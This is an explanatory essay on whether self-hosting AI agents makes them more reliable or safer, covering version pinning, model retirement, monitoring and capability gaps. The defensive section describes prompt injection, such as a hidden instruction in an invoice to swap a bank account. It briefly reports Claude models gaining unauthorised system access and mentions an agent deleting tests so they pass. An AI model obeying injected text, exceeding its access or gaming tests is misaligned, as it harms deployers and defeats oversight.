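# Self-hosting AI agents: does full control over the model make them safer?

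## What a self-hosting deployer controls

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Its deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work and answers for what it does. Many deployers pay a provider, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. Their agent sends the provider a request over the internet whenever it needs the model's next step. Other deployers self-host, which means they run the model on hardware they control. They use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run within the terms of its licence.

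Self-hosters and their suppliers claim that self-hosting has four benefits. Version pinning lets the deployer keep the exact version of the model and the software around it until it chooses to change them. Logging lets it keep a full record of what the agent and the model did. Isolation lets it cut the agent off from outside networks. Reproducibility lets it rerun a failed task under the same conditions to look for the cause. How much each benefit helps prevent failures depends on what the deployer would otherwise have used, because some hosted services already provide part of it.

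### The layers of an agent

When an engineer gives a coding agent a failing test in a company's billing code, the harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its instructions, passes on its tool calls and manages its memory. The model's first output is a request to run the test, so the harness runs it and returns the error message. The next output requests a source file, and a later one rewrites three lines of it. This loop continues until the test passes and the agent submits the change for review.

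The harness sits on top of the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, and the inference engine, which is the software that loads the weights and produces the model's output. Two widely used engines are vLLM and SGLang. An engine generates output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the engine picks one of those tokens. The logarithm of a token's probability is called its log probability. Stored log probabilities show how close the coding agent came to a different action at each step.

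Engines process many requests together to make full use of the hardware. The batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and because the chip rounds as it goes, the totals can differ slightly. An engine has batch invariance if a request gets the same numerical result whatever other requests the engine processes with it. Without this property, the coding agent may act differently at busy hours than at quiet ones, even with identical weights. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists changing batch sizes under server load among the reasons an agent's runs can differ even at temperature zero, the setting at which an engine always picks the most probable token.

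The billing agent's tools are a shell, a test runner and a repository client. They run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can reach. It might hold a copy of the repository but no password to the live billing database. The strictest restriction is an air gap, which means that the system has no network connection to the outside world. Logs are the last layer, and each of the other layers can write them. The harness records prompts and tool calls, the sandbox records commands and file changes, and the engine can record log probabilities and its own version.

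A deployer that uses a hosted model can see the weights and the engine only as an endpoint, which consists of a network address and a model name. *The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference* (Skelton, 2026) lists what can change while that name stays the same: the weights, the engine, the type of graphics processor, the template that formats each conversation, any hidden instructions from the platform, the safety filters and the routing between servers. A silent change is one that alters the model's outputs without being announced. Skelton writes for DigitalOcean, a cloud company that sells model hosting, and relies on public documentation and user complaints. This evidence is enough to show that silent changes can happen, but finding out how often they do requires measurement.

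### "Self-hosted" products without the model

Some products called "self-hosted" still leave the model with a provider. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announces a private beta in which customers run the harness, sandboxes, credentials and session history on their own systems. Requests to the Claude model still go to Anthropic or to a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic describes the harness as the agent's brain and the sandbox as its hands, which could easily mislead buyers, because a customer can host both without having the model's weights.

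*Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) reviews Anthropic's documentation to identify what leaves the customer's systems; Vonk did not run the beta. Every prompt and tool result goes to the provider. If that provider is Anthropic, each request also carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment, and no setting turns them off.

Anthropic offers a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic says that repository checkouts, build files and secrets stay on the customer's machines, while prompts, responses and tool results go to Anthropic, which stores the transcript. The billing agent's repository checkout would therefore stay on the customer's machines, but the text of each file the agent opens would go to Anthropic, because that text is a tool result. Red Hat, which sells software for running such sandboxes, tells customers that their "execution results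 stay on your infrastructure" but also describes a worker program that "posts results back". The first statement cannot be true of any result the model has to read, because that result must be sent to the model.

### Five hosting arrangements

A deployer can use a model in five main ways. It can request the model from a provider by an alias, a name that the provider may point at a newer version, or by a snapshot, a name meant to stand for one fixed version. It can use a third-party host, a company that serves other developers' open-weight models through its own paid service. It can use a closed model, whose weights are not public, on its own premises, since some developers install them there for customers. It can also run an open-weight model on its own machines.

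| Arrangement | Who can change the weights | Who can change the engine and serving system | Who can change the harness, tools and sandbox | Who can see the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's alias | Provider, whenever it repoints the name | Provider | Deployer, or the provider if it also hosts the agent | Provider receives every request and output; deployer has its own harness logs |
| Provider's snapshot | Nobody, until the provider retires it | Provider | Deployer, or the provider if it also hosts the agent | Provider receives every request and output; deployer has its own harness logs |
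| Open-weight model at a third-party host | Host, including their numerical precision | Host | Deployer | Host receives every request and output; deployer has its own harness logs |
| Closed model on the customer's premises | Supplier issues new versions; supplier or deployer installs them | Supplier issues updates; supplier or deployer installs them | Deployer, or the supplier if they come with its platform | Deployer; supplier as far as the contract and the network allow |
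| Open-weight model on the deployer's own machines | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

A deployer that runs a closed model on its own premises has less control than the location suggests, and how much less depends on the supplier. According to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google supplies, deploys and manages the software that serves its Gemini models, while the customer buys and maintains Google-certified hardware. The models run in confidential virtual machines, which Google uses to protect both the weights and the customer's prompts during processing. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reported that the wider platform comes with "zero-touch updates" and audit logs for the customer. Automatic updates keep a system patched, but they are incompatible with pinning it to one version.

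Google also sells an air-gapped version. A customer who operates it must install each new software release within 30 days of notice. The contract defines "Software" and "Google Models" separately, so this rule covers the serving software but does not clearly extend to the weights. The contract also forbids reverse engineering and requires the customer to delete the software when the subscription ends. Google markets an architecture for running agents, including coding agents, inside the same boundary on the customer's side.

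Cohere, another developer of closed models, hands over more. Its *Private Deployment* describes giving customers a licence key and a set of containers, which are packaged programs that customers download and run themselves. A container does not change after the download, so the customer self-hosts a closed model and can keep its version fixed. In *Private deployments*, Cohere promises that it has "zero access" to the data. On an air-gapped installation, the customer does not have to rely on that promise, because there is no connection through which the data could leave.

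### Compared with an alias, a snapshot or a third-party host

Self-hosting has a clear advantage over calling a model through an alias, because the provider can change the model behind the alias. OpenAI's *Changelog* has four entries between 5 May and 6 August 2026 in which the company released or updated the model behind chat-latest. OpenAI announced each change and recommends other models for production use, but a coding agent that called chat-latest would still have changed models with no edit to its own code. Anthropic has also had aliases. In a 2025 version of its *Models overview*, it told customers that it typically moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release, and it recommended specific versions for production.

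A deployer can avoid all this without buying any hardware, by calling a snapshot instead. It does need to check which names are snapshots, because a name without a date can now be either a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that undated names have each stood for one fixed version since the Claude 4.6 generation, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5, from the generation before, is an alias. OpenAI's gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol, but its reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot of that model, gpt-6-astra, which has no date.

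Self-hosting also gives a deployer control of the serving system, which a provider's snapshot does not. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a snapshot fixed but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and acknowledges that such updates occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior". Only the deployer can judge whether a difference is minor for a particular agent. OpenAI reworked its inference system in February 2026 so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster on unchanged weights. In March it fixed a bug in the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images, under the same model name, and told customers that some image tasks might improve. The fix would not have affected a coding agent that reads only text, but it might have affected one that checks web pages from screenshots.

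Specifying a snapshot by name does not guarantee that it will answer. Vonk found that Anthropic's self-hosted agent server has a fallback setting, which is on from the start when Anthropic is the provider. A request that the safety classifiers block may then get its answer from a different and possibly weaker version of Claude. The switch appears in the session record, but the deployer gets no alert. A deployer that knows about the fallback setting can turn it off.

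OpenAI also retires its snapshots, while weights on the deployer's own disk have no shutdown date. Under OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. Specialised variants, including some coding models, get at least three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI will shut down the GPT-5 snapshot dated 7 August 2025 on 11 December 2026. If the billing agent ran on that snapshot and an auditor asks in 2027 why it changed an invoice, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to replay the run on the same model, unless OpenAI has agreed to provide dedicated capacity.

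Self-hosting gives a deployer slightly more control over versions than a provider's pinned snapshot does, because the deployer also controls the inference engine and decides when to retire the model. The advantage is less clear for logging. Any deployer that runs its own harness can record prompts, tool calls and results, regardless of who hosts the model, though self-hosting adds records from inside the engine. Self-hosting makes a large difference to isolation. An agent that calls a provider's snapshot needs a connection to that provider, so an air-gapped agent needs a model running inside the isolated network, whether that model is open or closed.

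People often treat using an open-weight model and self-hosting it as the same thing, but a third party can also host the model. Skelton reports that hosts often name an endpoint after the open-weight model without disclosing the engine version or the quantisation, which is the reduction of the weights' numerical precision to save memory and money. Two hosts can therefore sell different systems under one model name, and either can change its system without changing the name. A deployer using such a host has no more control over the serving system than a provider's customer has, and possibly less information about it. However, because the weights are public, the deployer can download them, run the model itself and compare the outputs. Since some deployers use third-party hosts, figures on the use of open-weight models overstate how many self-host.

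### Reliability and safety

An agent is reliable if it does the same acceptable thing each time, and safe if its failures do little harm. Rabanser and colleagues score the two separately. Their reliability score averages consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, meaning how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success. For one part of consistency, they run each task several times and compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all of five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in three scores 0.04, and one that fails all five also scores 1. The definition of reliability above therefore also requires acceptable behavior, because a billing agent that always makes the failing test pass by deleting it is perfectly consistent.

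To score an agent's safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that it breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtract the result from 1. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. All 15 models they tested came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so their results do not show whether self-hosting would raise either score.

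Two of the four claimed benefits, version pinning and reproducibility, concern reliability. They keep the agent's conditions constant but don't improve its behaviour, so a pinned model that tends to delete tests will still tend to delete them. Isolation concerns safety. It limits how far a mistake can spread but doesn't make mistakes rarer, and the billing agent can still damage anything the sandbox lets it edit. Logging improves neither reliability nor safety unless someone reads the logs and changes something as a result.

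## The case that full control makes agents more reliable

Supporters of self-hosting argue that it lets deployers know whether their test results apply to live work. A test measures one combination of weights, inference engine, harness and tools, and its result applies to live work only if the agent uses the same combination there. Deployers who self-host can make sure of this, while a provider's customers have to trust the provider for some of it. Supporters mostly accept that freezing a model does not improve its behaviour.

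The companies that press this argument hardest sell products for self-hosting. Red Hat sells a platform for running models on a customer's own machines. The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies hardware for such machines and publishes open-weight models called Nemotron. NVIDIA's *Do you have to run your own model to freeze AI behavior?* (2026) calls self-hosting "the strongest way to freeze behavior you must own", but it answers the title question with a no and says a pinned version from a provider can be enough for low-risk work.

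Researchers with no such products have reached similar views. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe a "versioning problem" in which past results are of little use for judging a model if its name may later refer to a different one. They write that a downloaded model is fixed by definition. Nine of the ten authors work at universities and the other at EleutherAI, a developer of open models. In medicine, *A review for navigating the trade-offs* rates reproducibility as strong for open models on a hospital's own machines and limited for proprietary hosted ones. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* recommends both self-hosting and continuous benchmarking as protections against opaque updates. *From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation* (2026) makes the same case for industry, but adds that fully local systems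 of several agents remain largely unexplored in its field. All of these are judgements about what each arrangement allows, not counts of how often agents failed under each.

### When an output is an action

An agent's harness acts directly on the model's output, whereas a person who gets a slightly wrong answer from a chatbot can rephrase the question. Each tool call must also match the exact format the tool expects, and one malformed call in a sequence of six can break the whole task. In Red Hat's running example, an agent that keeps retrying a failed call creates 43 duplicate tickets. The agent also tells a customer that the refund window is 90 days when it is 30, and the company ends up honouring a $280 return.

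Small changes in a model's error rate have larger effects on long tasks. Suppose the billing agent gets 99.9% of its tool calls right and one wrong call ruins a task. It then completes about 99.4% of six-call tasks and 95% of fifty-call tasks. If a change to the model lowers the rate per call to 99%, those figures fall to 94% and 61%. Real agents recover from some errors, so the drop would usually be smaller, but a change too slight for a chat user to notice could still make an agent fail many more tasks.

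A small model change can also reverse a decision that depends on a threshold. In a credit experiment in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026), a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's cut-off. An auditor who had only the refreshed model could not reproduce the earlier denial. Han sorts agents by whether they assist, recommend, act with approval or act alone, and argues that a lender must keep more evidence at each higher level of authority, even if the model is the same.

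Red Hat's example gives only limited support to the case for full control. The company blames the failures on missing infrastructure around the agent, not on a provider's update, and says that self-hosting does not prevent hallucinated output. It also says that most companies chose hosted models for their agents because open-weight models on their own machines were not reliable enough at calling tools. Red Hat says its work on the vLLM engine is closing that gap, but the article gives no figures. A deployer who self-hosts could therefore get an unchanging system that has a higher failure rate from the start.

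### From test to deployment

In its strongest form the argument is a procedure. For the billing agent it would run as follows:

1. **Test a fixed system.** The deployer runs the agent on a set of billing tasks with known acceptable outcomes. The system under test includes the harness. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* compares a prompt to a program and the model with its harness to the software that runs it, so swapping either is like swapping the compiler.
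2. **Freeze it.** The deployer stores the weights, engine, harness, prompts and settings. NVIDIA's list also includes the guardrails, any adapters (small add-ons to the weights) and the test results.
3. **Deploy exactly what passed.** A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets the deployer check that the live files match the tested ones.
4. **Record everything.** Each action goes into the log with the version of the system that produced it.
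5. **Replay failures.** When the agent changes the wrong invoice, engineers restore the same system and the same inputs and look for the step that went wrong.
6. **Change only after a new test.** A new model, engine or prompt goes back to step 1, and the old version stays available in case the new one fails in use.

Industrial engineers already recommend much of this. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that plant operators log the model's identifier with every decision and replay recorded faults at every update. A separate validator program then checks whether each proposed action is acceptable. This is a better test than comparing the new text with the old, because differently worded answers can lead to the same valve setting. The tutorial also advises operators to treat the output format as a fixed requirement, since an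 update is more likely to break the format than the reasoning.

A provider's customer can carry out most of steps 1, 4 and 6, but cannot store the model or check the files behind the endpoint. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) lists six things that researchers must keep constant to reproduce an agent: the weights, the template that formats the conversation, the sampling settings, the random seeds, the request protocol and the host. Closed commercial services make at least three of these harder to keep constant, because they withdraw named versions, change behaviour through silent updates and hide the template. However, the study's own headline results came from an open-weight model on a paid hosted service. The study relied on anyone being able to download the same weights and rerun the work, and it did not need to self-host for that.

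Michaelov and colleagues advise users of open-weight models to keep their own copy of the weights, because a public repository can update or remove a model. They also advise recording the hardware, software and quantisation, because these can alter the outputs of identical weights, which limits what a replay can prove.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the billing agent completes 300 acceptance runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% for *p* = 1% and smaller for any higher rate. The deployer can therefore set the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at roughly 1%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of failure-free runs. Here, 3/300 gives 1%, and a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 failure-free runs.

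The bound still allows an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a week to fail ten times a week. But the deployer can use it to plan, for instance when deciding how many of the agent's changes a person should review.

The bound applies only to the system that ran the tests. If a provider changes the model the next morning without telling the deployer, the 300 runs provide no evidence about the version now editing invoices. Because the deployer is unaware of the change, it does not know to rerun the tests, which it would need to do to find out whether the new version is better or worse.

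A provider's customer can recover much of the protection against large silent changes by testing frequently, but little of the protection against small ones. *The Ship-and-Pin Trap*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends running 50 to 100 carefully chosen prompts every day or every week to catch changes. Suppose a silent change raised the billing agent's failure rate to 3%, and the checks behaved like a random sample of its tasks. With 50 checks a day, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 78% after one day and 95% after two. If the rate rose only to 0.5%, the chance after one day would be 22%.

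*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a more formal version for hosted models. The deployer writes down what the application requires, groups its tests by risk, and blocks an update if any group scores below its threshold. In the paper's exploratory trial, the separate scores revealed regressions that the overall score had hidden. This method works well when a provider announces a new version and lets customers choose when to switch. If the provider changes the model silently, the change is already live by the time the deployer tests for it. How often that happens is an empirical question.

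The deployer's own staff can still invalidate the bound when the model is self-hosted. If an engineer upgrades vLLM, the 300 runs no longer apply, just as they wouldn't after a provider's change, but at least someone in the organisation knows about the upgrade.

The calculation also assumes that live tasks resemble the test tasks, which pinning cannot ensure. If the company starts billing in a second currency, the agent will receive invoices unlike any in its tests. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, distinguishes this problem from vendors' updates. A laboratory that buys new analysers, changes its reference ranges or begins to serve different patients may invalidate an earlier evaluation, even though the model is unchanged.

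The choice of test tasks also matters, because 300 variations on ten invoices are much weaker evidence than 300 unrelated invoices. Han found that a system assessing real credit applications could be perfectly reproducible after losing the ability to tell cases apart. Such a system would pass any number of acceptance runs in which the right answer was always the same.

### Version pinning as a formal control

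Some industries have turned this reasoning into rules. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes pinning in its catalogue of controls for multi-agent systems. *AI Model Version Pinning* requires a company to keep a registry that fixes "an explicit, immutable model version" for each approved model in production. If the provider changes the underlying version, the company must approve the model again before using it.

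FINOS says the control addresses two threats, silent changes by providers and outputs that vary between identical requests. Pinning directly addresses only the silent changes.

FINOS does not require self-hosting, and a dated snapshot from a provider could satisfy the wording. However, the registry entry would be weaker than one for a downloaded model, which can include a hash that an auditor can check against the file. The entry for a hosted model holds a name, and the company can re-approve a changed version only if it learns of the change.

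Banks already control changes to the models behind their lending decisions through model-risk governance. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) summarizes this as requiring every change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to undo it. New weights are hard to govern this way because nobody can read the difference between two sets of weights as a list of named changes. The paper therefore keeps the weights fixed and improves a credit agent only through edits to its harness, which are a few lines of text that a reviewer can read and reverse. Each version gets a hash, and the log links its records so that deleting or reordering one breaks the chain. All 540 logs from the experiments passed a check for such breaks.

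The paper states that its log does not cover changes on a provider's side. For a hosted model, the bank also needs a pinned version, fixed sampling settings, recorded tool responses and regular tests with the same prompts. Han likewise considers pinning and tamper-proof logging standard controls, but insufficient for a hosted model. He wants lenders to renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the stored evidence changes materially.

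Self-hosting may not be enough to meet European rules for making medicines. EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, is drafting guidance on AI in manufacturing, known as Annex 22. According to Scilife, a company that sells quality-management software, the draft covers models whose parameters stay fixed in operation, and a manufacturer may introduce a retrained model only as a controlled change. A self-hosted open-weight model could meet that condition. However, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the draft also says manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications, because their outputs are probabilistic. EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026 but did not amend the draft, so even an LLM agent with fixed parameters would still fall outside what the draft allows in critical applications.

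*Artificial intelligence in orthopaedics should be built with surgeons* argues that the size of a model matters less than who "holds the update loop", meaning who can retrain the model on local results, audit its failures and withdraw it. Open weights give a hospital that power, but the article suggests that a hospital could also get part of it by contract, through version records, incident reports and agreed conditions for rollback. A contract would suit a hospital that has a strong purchasing department but no staff who can run the hardware.

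A version record alone is a weak safeguard. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, says that configuration management lets engineers attribute a result to one configuration and gives them a working version to go back to. It also cautions that a version record does not show that anyone validated each change.

### Retirement and withdrawal of hosted models

A deployer can use a pinned hosted snapshot only while the provider offers it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, and its notice for recent retirements has been close to that minimum. OpenAI usually gives longer notice but reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. The ages in the table are counted from the date in each snapshot's name.

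| Snapshot | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 days | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | Nearly 15 months |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
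| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 29 months |

OpenAI gave three months' notice of retirement for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o instead of its usual six, and its list of retirements includes no reason. Retirement dates for the same model can also differ between sellers. For example, Amazon sets its own schedule for Claude models on its Bedrock service.

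Vendors can also shut down testing tools. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals product and told users to move to Promptfoo. A deployer that kept its acceptance tests in Evals had to rebuild its process for checking new models while its old models were approaching retirement.

Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, and it acknowledges that this forces users to migrate and cuts researchers off from models they are studying. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again someday, but deployers cannot rely on that when planning a service.

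Governments can also end access, with far less warning. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department. The order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. This was the first time the US had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

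The government acted because of a method for bypassing Fable's safeguards, though Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source predicted that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that in October the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models, so customers could not tell which models it covered.

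The episode is good evidence that a hosted model can become unavailable overnight, but weaker evidence that deployers must self-host to protect themselves. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a deployer whose agent ran on an older Claude snapshot lost nothing. One that had tested a second provider's model could have switched to it. Testing is essential because the 1% bound doesn't hold for an untested fallback, just as it doesn't hold after a silent change. NVIDIA advises treating providers as replaceable and keeping a tested open model in reserve, which requires much less hardware than running everything on an open model.

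Nobody can switch off a downloaded model in this way. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter supporting open models with 25 signatories including Microsoft, Mistral, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, warns that reliance on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". It also acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, which it treats as a risk because nobody can recall a dangerous model. For the same reason, nobody can take away a self-hoster's copy.

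The security covers only the version already on disk. Rozenshtein thinks export-control law applies most clearly to weights, so a government could restrict future releases. Developers can also stop publishing them. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), from a team building fully open models, warns that an organisation relying on other people's weights may reach a "dead end" if new releases stop or come with stricter licences. The organisation could still use its current model and train it further, but could not rebuild it without the original data and training recipe.

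### The cost of staying on an old version

Critics of pinning reply that a pinned model becomes outdated, and that replacing it takes more work the longer it stays in use. *The Ship-and-Pin Trap* describes three kinds of dependency that build up unnoticed. Prompts come to rely on how one model interprets vague instructions. Other programs rely on the exact format of its output. Test thresholds reflect its typical mistakes, so a better model may score worse. tianpan.co reports that when teams moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, about 15% of calls in some data-extraction jobs returned text that their programs could no longer parse. The post does not name the teams, so the figure is best treated as an anecdote. But even a small fraction of that failure rate would be a serious regression for a billing agent that had passed 300 clean runs.

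The interface to a model also changes. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated 21 October 2026, and its newer models reject any value but the default even under earlier versions. A deployer that had always tested at temperature zero cannot test those newer models the same way.

Deployers who self-host still have to do this work, but without a deadline. That may even make the problem worse, because a deployer with no shutdown date has no set date by which it must check how far its system has fallen behind. A frozen coding agent keeps writing code for the library versions that were current when developers trained its model, and a frozen engine keeps its security flaws.

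The blog's remedy applies equally to hosted and self-hosted models. Within two weeks of a successor's release, the deployer runs its full tests on both versions and records the difference in each category, without committing to a move. It also keeps each important prompt working on both. Doing this regularly replaces one large migration with a series of small repairs. A self-hoster can then keep running the old model until the new one has passed 300 runs of its own, whereas a company whose agent calls Claude Opus 4.5 has to finish migrating by 22 January.

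## Two opposing views: provider management is safer, or hosting matters little

People who think providers should run the models start from the point that a deployer whose model has no shutdown date has no deadline for fixing its flaws. A provider can repair a fault for all its customers at once, watch for abnormal use, employ specialists in serving models, and offer stronger models than anyone can download. Other critics think it matters little where the model runs, because a deployer gets most of the useful control by managing the harness, sandbox and logs, and can leave the weights with someone else.

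### Weaknesses that stay in a pinned model

Agents read text that strangers wrote, and an attacker can hide instructions in it. In a prompt injection, the agent treats such text as a command from its user. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the bank account number that the billing agent has on file. A pinned model that follows this instruction today will still follow it next year, unless the deployer replaces the model or blocks the attack elsewhere in the system.

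The 300 clean acceptance runs are weak evidence about this risk. The 1% bound holds only if live tasks resemble a random sample of the test tasks, but an attacker chooses the input most likely to cause a failure. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt against the pinned model has a 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will work. Against a newer model with a rate of 0.2%, that chance would be 18%.

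Open weights make attacks easier. An attacker can download the same model, try thousands of wordings in private and send the deployer only the one that works. The attacker still has to guess which instructions and tools the harness gives the model, but has plenty of time to do so if the model stays in service for two years.

How much a deployer gains by upgrading depends on how much better newer models resist prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) credits better safeguards and training with steadily reducing the likelihood of agent failures. This is a developer's general statement about its own products, so it is weak evidence about injection. Anthropic also says the potential damage from a failure grows as agents gain abilities and access. Deployers can't count on staff to catch what the model misses, either. In Claude Code, users approved about 93%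 of the permission requests they saw and paid less attention to each one as the number rose.

A customer who pins a provider's model snapshot has frozen weights too, but the provider can still update the safety classifiers around those weights when it learns of a new attack. A self-hoster can put a filter in front of its own model, but its staff must learn of the attack and update the filter themselves.

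### Who installs the patches

An inference engine is server software, and a flaw in it may let an attacker crash the machine or take it over. A provider that finds such a flaw in its own engine can install the fix without asking anyone, though the same power lets it make silent changes. If it had to wait for all customers to repeat their acceptance tests, the flaw would remain unfixed for longer.

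Suppliers that let customers run their software try to limit this delay by contract. Owen (2026), in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*, cites a report by The New Stack, a technology news site, on the self-hosted agent service that Anthropic announced in November. According to the report, customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. Owen concludes that the service suits only teams that can respond at any hour. Google gives customers who run its air-gapped platform 30 days to install a new release. A deployer that downloads vLLM and an open-weight model has no such deadline, and no supplier has to notify it of problems.

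Supporters of self-hosting reply that a deployer can schedule its own updates and patch the engine without touching the weights. The 300-run bound no longer holds after a patch, so the deployer has to run the tests again. If a billing task takes five minutes, 300 runs take 25 hours one after another, or two and a half hours on ten copies of the agent. A deployer with an automated test suite could therefore patch and retest within a working day. Without one, the staff must choose between running an untested engine and doing nothing, which leaves a known security hole in place.

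Self-hosters have to maintain more than the engine. Every, a company with a small engineering team, used to run dozens of agents on rented virtual machines with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. According to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026), engineers repeatedly had to repair crashes and renew expired logins, and the company moved its agent to Anthropic's hosted service. The case counts against running one's own harness at least as much as against running one's own model, so it is also awkward for the view that hosting matters little.

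### Monitoring across accounts

Providers can notice patterns that no single customer sees. If an attacker sends the same doctored invoice to forty companies, each company sees one strange invoice, but a provider that serves all forty could see the repetition. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes a similar argument about misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange separately and then deletes it will miss the connection. Anthropic adds that thieves have used stolen customer credentials, and that this is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. Someone who stole the billing agent's access key could run other jobs on the company's account at night, and each request might look ordinary by itself.

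This kind of monitoring requires the provider to keep data. Many regulated companies had zero data retention, under which the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 and applied it from 9 June 2026 to organisations that had zero data retention, though it later exempted some of them. Many customers found it hard to use a model with 30-day retention.

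Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is the compromise Anthropic worked out with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the activity records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any warning to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic put zero data retention with these safeguards into beta on 23 November. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that a similar OpenAI project, Private Safety Processing, would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or responses behind it.

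Under both designs, a deployer can have a provider's monitoring without giving the provider a lasting copy of its records. But Anthropic's version relies on the customer to review the alerts, and if nobody does, the monitoring is no more useful than an unread log. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, security managers at regulated firms must now staff the alert queue themselves.

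Monitoring also covers fewer kinds of failure than its supporters sometimes imply. Anthropic's system looks for serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for evidence that someone has stolen or leaked a customer's credentials. A billing agent that changes the wrong invoice by mistake would trigger neither check. Self-hosters have less need of the credential checks, because a stolen key is of little use to an outsider when the model can be reached only from inside the company's network, but they do lose the comparison with other companies. Serious failures can also happen with a provider in charge. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

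### The capability gap

A deployer that insists on open weights gives up the strongest models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, which is the relevant figure for a deployer whose rules exclude Chinese models. In October, the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). That gap would matter more to a company whose agents search for security flaws than to one whose agents edit invoices.

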